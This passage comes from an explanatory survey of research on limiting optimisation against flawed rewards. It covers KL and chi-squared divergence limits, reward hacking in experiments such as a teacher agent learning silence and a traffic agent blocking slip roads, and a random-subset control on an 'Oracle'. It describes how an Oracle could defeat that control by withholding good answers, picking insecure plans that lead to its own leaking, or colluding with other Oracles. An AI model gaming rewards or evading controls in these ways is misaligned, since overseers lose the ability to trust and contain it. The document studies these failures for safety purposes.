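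*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, the learned evaluators used in training, to find out which case applies to language models. It used each to score 30,000 random sequences, and one of them to score another 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using the best text from that search in 1 per cent of outputs would take over 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

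That is reassuring about those two models under that search, but there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Other researchers had already found that optimising small reward models too much lowers true quality. The paper's suggested explanation is that error and value aren't independent. Its theorem also shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist. Training might never produce them, and according to the paper, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow.

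### When the base policy is itself a prediction

Designers also rarely have the trusted person's policy, only a model that has learned to predict it. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent and the person can each have a small KL divergence from the model while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. If the person never presses a certain button and the model gives pressing it a 1 per cent chance, the person's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes presses a button the person never presses.

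Their main theorem concerns a base policy that imitates people by Bayesian prediction. The policy considers every program that could describe people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. By the theorem, after any event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility with only a small KL divergence from the base policy. Measured in bits, this divergence is at most the length of a program that specifies the utility function, the event and a number that sets the target, plus a small constant.

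The proof pairs each model of the demonstrator with a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the new event, so no earlier evidence can distinguish the two, and then predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the agent's utility. If the twin's program is 30 bits longer, it keeps at least about a billionth of the original's weight. The imitator must therefore assign the maximising policy a probability of about one in a billion once the event occurs. Adopting that policy completely adds at most 30 bits, or 21 nats, to the agent's divergence from the imitator, however long the agent then runs. An agent allowed an average divergence of 0.08 nats per action would be allowed that much in total after about 260 actions.

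More training data hardly helps. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the new data, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so the researchers also tested a real one. They used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base policy and trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). They fixed the budget because an ordinary penalty had either stopped the agent from learning at all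 or become too small to matter once the agent found a high-scoring strategy.

The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, which was apparently better than risking a negative reply. The agent used most of its nats at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence, and staying silent then used almost none. The 10-nat agent did the same with only moderate success. A language model used to compare the teachers chose Mixtral's own over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

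For this behaviour to diverge from the demonstrators' by only 10 nats, about one teacher in 22,000 would have to keep saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Cohen and colleagues find that implausible and conclude that the agent stayed close to Mixtral while moving further from the people Mixtral had learned from. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total KL divergence over a conversation.

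A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment used only one fairly old model and a few training runs. It supports the claim that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the simplest behaviours available to a stronger agent would include dangerous ones.

Cohen and colleagues propose basing the limit on the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to each action, which is the rule used by the imitator that asks for help. Lowering an action's base probability can only make the limit on that action stricter. So if the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the limit is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator, and the agent can't take an action the demonstrator would never take. But if the plausible models agree on the probability of an action the demonstrator takes once in a million times, a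 limit of 4.6 nats could still let the agent take it with a probability of 38 per cent. Nobody yet knows how to compute this base policy for a realistic system.

### Limiting what the agent brings about

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence and applying it to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions. In one example, an AI controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often an agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less.

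They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r in the situations and actions the base policy produces. Let P be the agent's improvement on the proxy and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If the agent stays within situations and actions the base policy sometimes produces, its improvement in true reward is at least

(P − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

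with both improvements measured in standard deviations under the base policy. With r at 0.8, P at 1 and χ² at 1, true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the bound can't rule out a loss but does cap it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a limit raised it by blocking the slip roads. Cars on the motorway could then move freely, but people waiting to join it never got home. The table gives median true reward, where higher is better.

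| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every proxy did serious damage without a limit, and both limits prevented nearly all of it. The insulin result is the strongest evidence for comparing policies on more than their actions. For the chatbot, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, and the gain from chi-squared is small. In the pandemic simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL limit on situations, so KL isn't always worse than chi-squared. The figures overstate how well every method would work in practice, because each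 uses the strength of limit that turned out best for the true reward, which designers wouldn't know in advance.

In Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the agent prepares for the worst reward function that has the required correlation with its proxy. This leads to a tighter bound:

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

In the first example above, the new formula guarantees an improvement of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With χ² at 99 and no improvement on the proxy, it limits the loss to 6.0 standard deviations instead of 7.5. Both formulas become positive at the same point, so the new one guarantees larger improvements, but only in cases where the old one already guaranteed some. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method across five environments. They also note that in situations the base policy never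 reaches, the worst possible reward can be arbitrarily bad.

Both bounds require the correct r, which is hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and a disaster with a base probability of one in a million reduces the reward by a million points. The disaster raises the standard deviation of true reward to about 1,000. A proxy that tracks ordinary rewards well but ignores the disaster might have a correlation of 0.8 with true reward in everyday data and less than 0.001 overall. A sample of 10,000 actions would contain no disaster 99 per cent of the time, so designers would probably use 0.8 and get a guarantee that doesn't apply.

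### Choosing from a random subset

A quantilizer must actually sample at random, and a misaligned agent might only pretend to. *How to safely use an optimizer* proposes imposing the randomness from outside. The designers ask a powerful optimiser, the Oracle, for any output that is good enough, and accept it only if it belongs to a subset they have drawn at random. If dangerous outputs are rare enough, the subset probably contains none of them, and in that case the designers will reject any dangerous output the Oracle gives them.

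Let S be the number of outputs that are good enough and B the number that are dangerous. A random function assigns each output to one of m groups, and the designers accept only outputs in the first group. Each dangerous output has a 1/m chance of being in that group, so the chance that the group contains any dangerous outputs is at most B/m. On average, the group contains S/m outputs that are good enough. If the function places any two outputs independently, the chance that the group contains no output that is good enough is at most m/S.

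For example, let S be a trillion, B be 10,000 and m be 100 million. The Oracle can choose among about 10,000 good outputs. The chance that any dangerous output is available is at most one in 10,000, and the chance that no good output is available is also at most one in 10,000. These figures don't depend on how smart the Oracle is. The designers can define the subset with a simple mathematical function instead of listing it, and they can check any output quickly. However, 10,000 separate requests would again bring the total bound on risk to 1.

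If m is close to S, only about one good output remains. The method then works like a quantilizer whose base policy chooses uniformly among all possible outputs. Designers who want a different base policy can give outputs different weights.

The method requires B to be far smaller than S. The post argues that this is plausible because a plan for taking over the world has to be extremely well optimised, and highly optimised outputs are rare. A commenter replies that many harms need no such plan, since software is normally insecure unless someone makes an effort to secure it. In his example, the Oracle gives a sound plan to cure cancer, but the plan stores its results in a database that still has its default password. Someone finds the database, and soon anyone can download a copy of the Oracle from the internet.

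The commenter adds that a single bit of malicious choice could be enough if the Oracle could pick an insecure database over an equally suitable secure one. Another commenter replies that the Oracle couldn't choose the database separately. If only two good outputs were left in the subset, it would choose between two complete plans drawn at random. If half of all good plans used the insecure database, the chance that at least one of the two did would be 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single random plan. With 10,000 plans left, the Oracle could almost certainly find one that used it. The subset protects people from harms that are rare among good plans but does little about common ones. The post acknowledges this limitation and recommends the method only for goals that most good outputs would achieve safely.

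Choosing m is also difficult, because nobody knows S or B. If the Oracle returns nothing, the subset may contain no good output, so the obvious response is to reduce m and try again. A misaligned Oracle could exploit this by withholding good answers until m is low enough to let a dangerous one through. In the example, reducing m from 100 million to 10,000 would raise the bound on danger from one in 10,000 to 1. The post suggests comparing answers from several different Oracles, but says that sufficiently capable ones might all adopt the same strategy.
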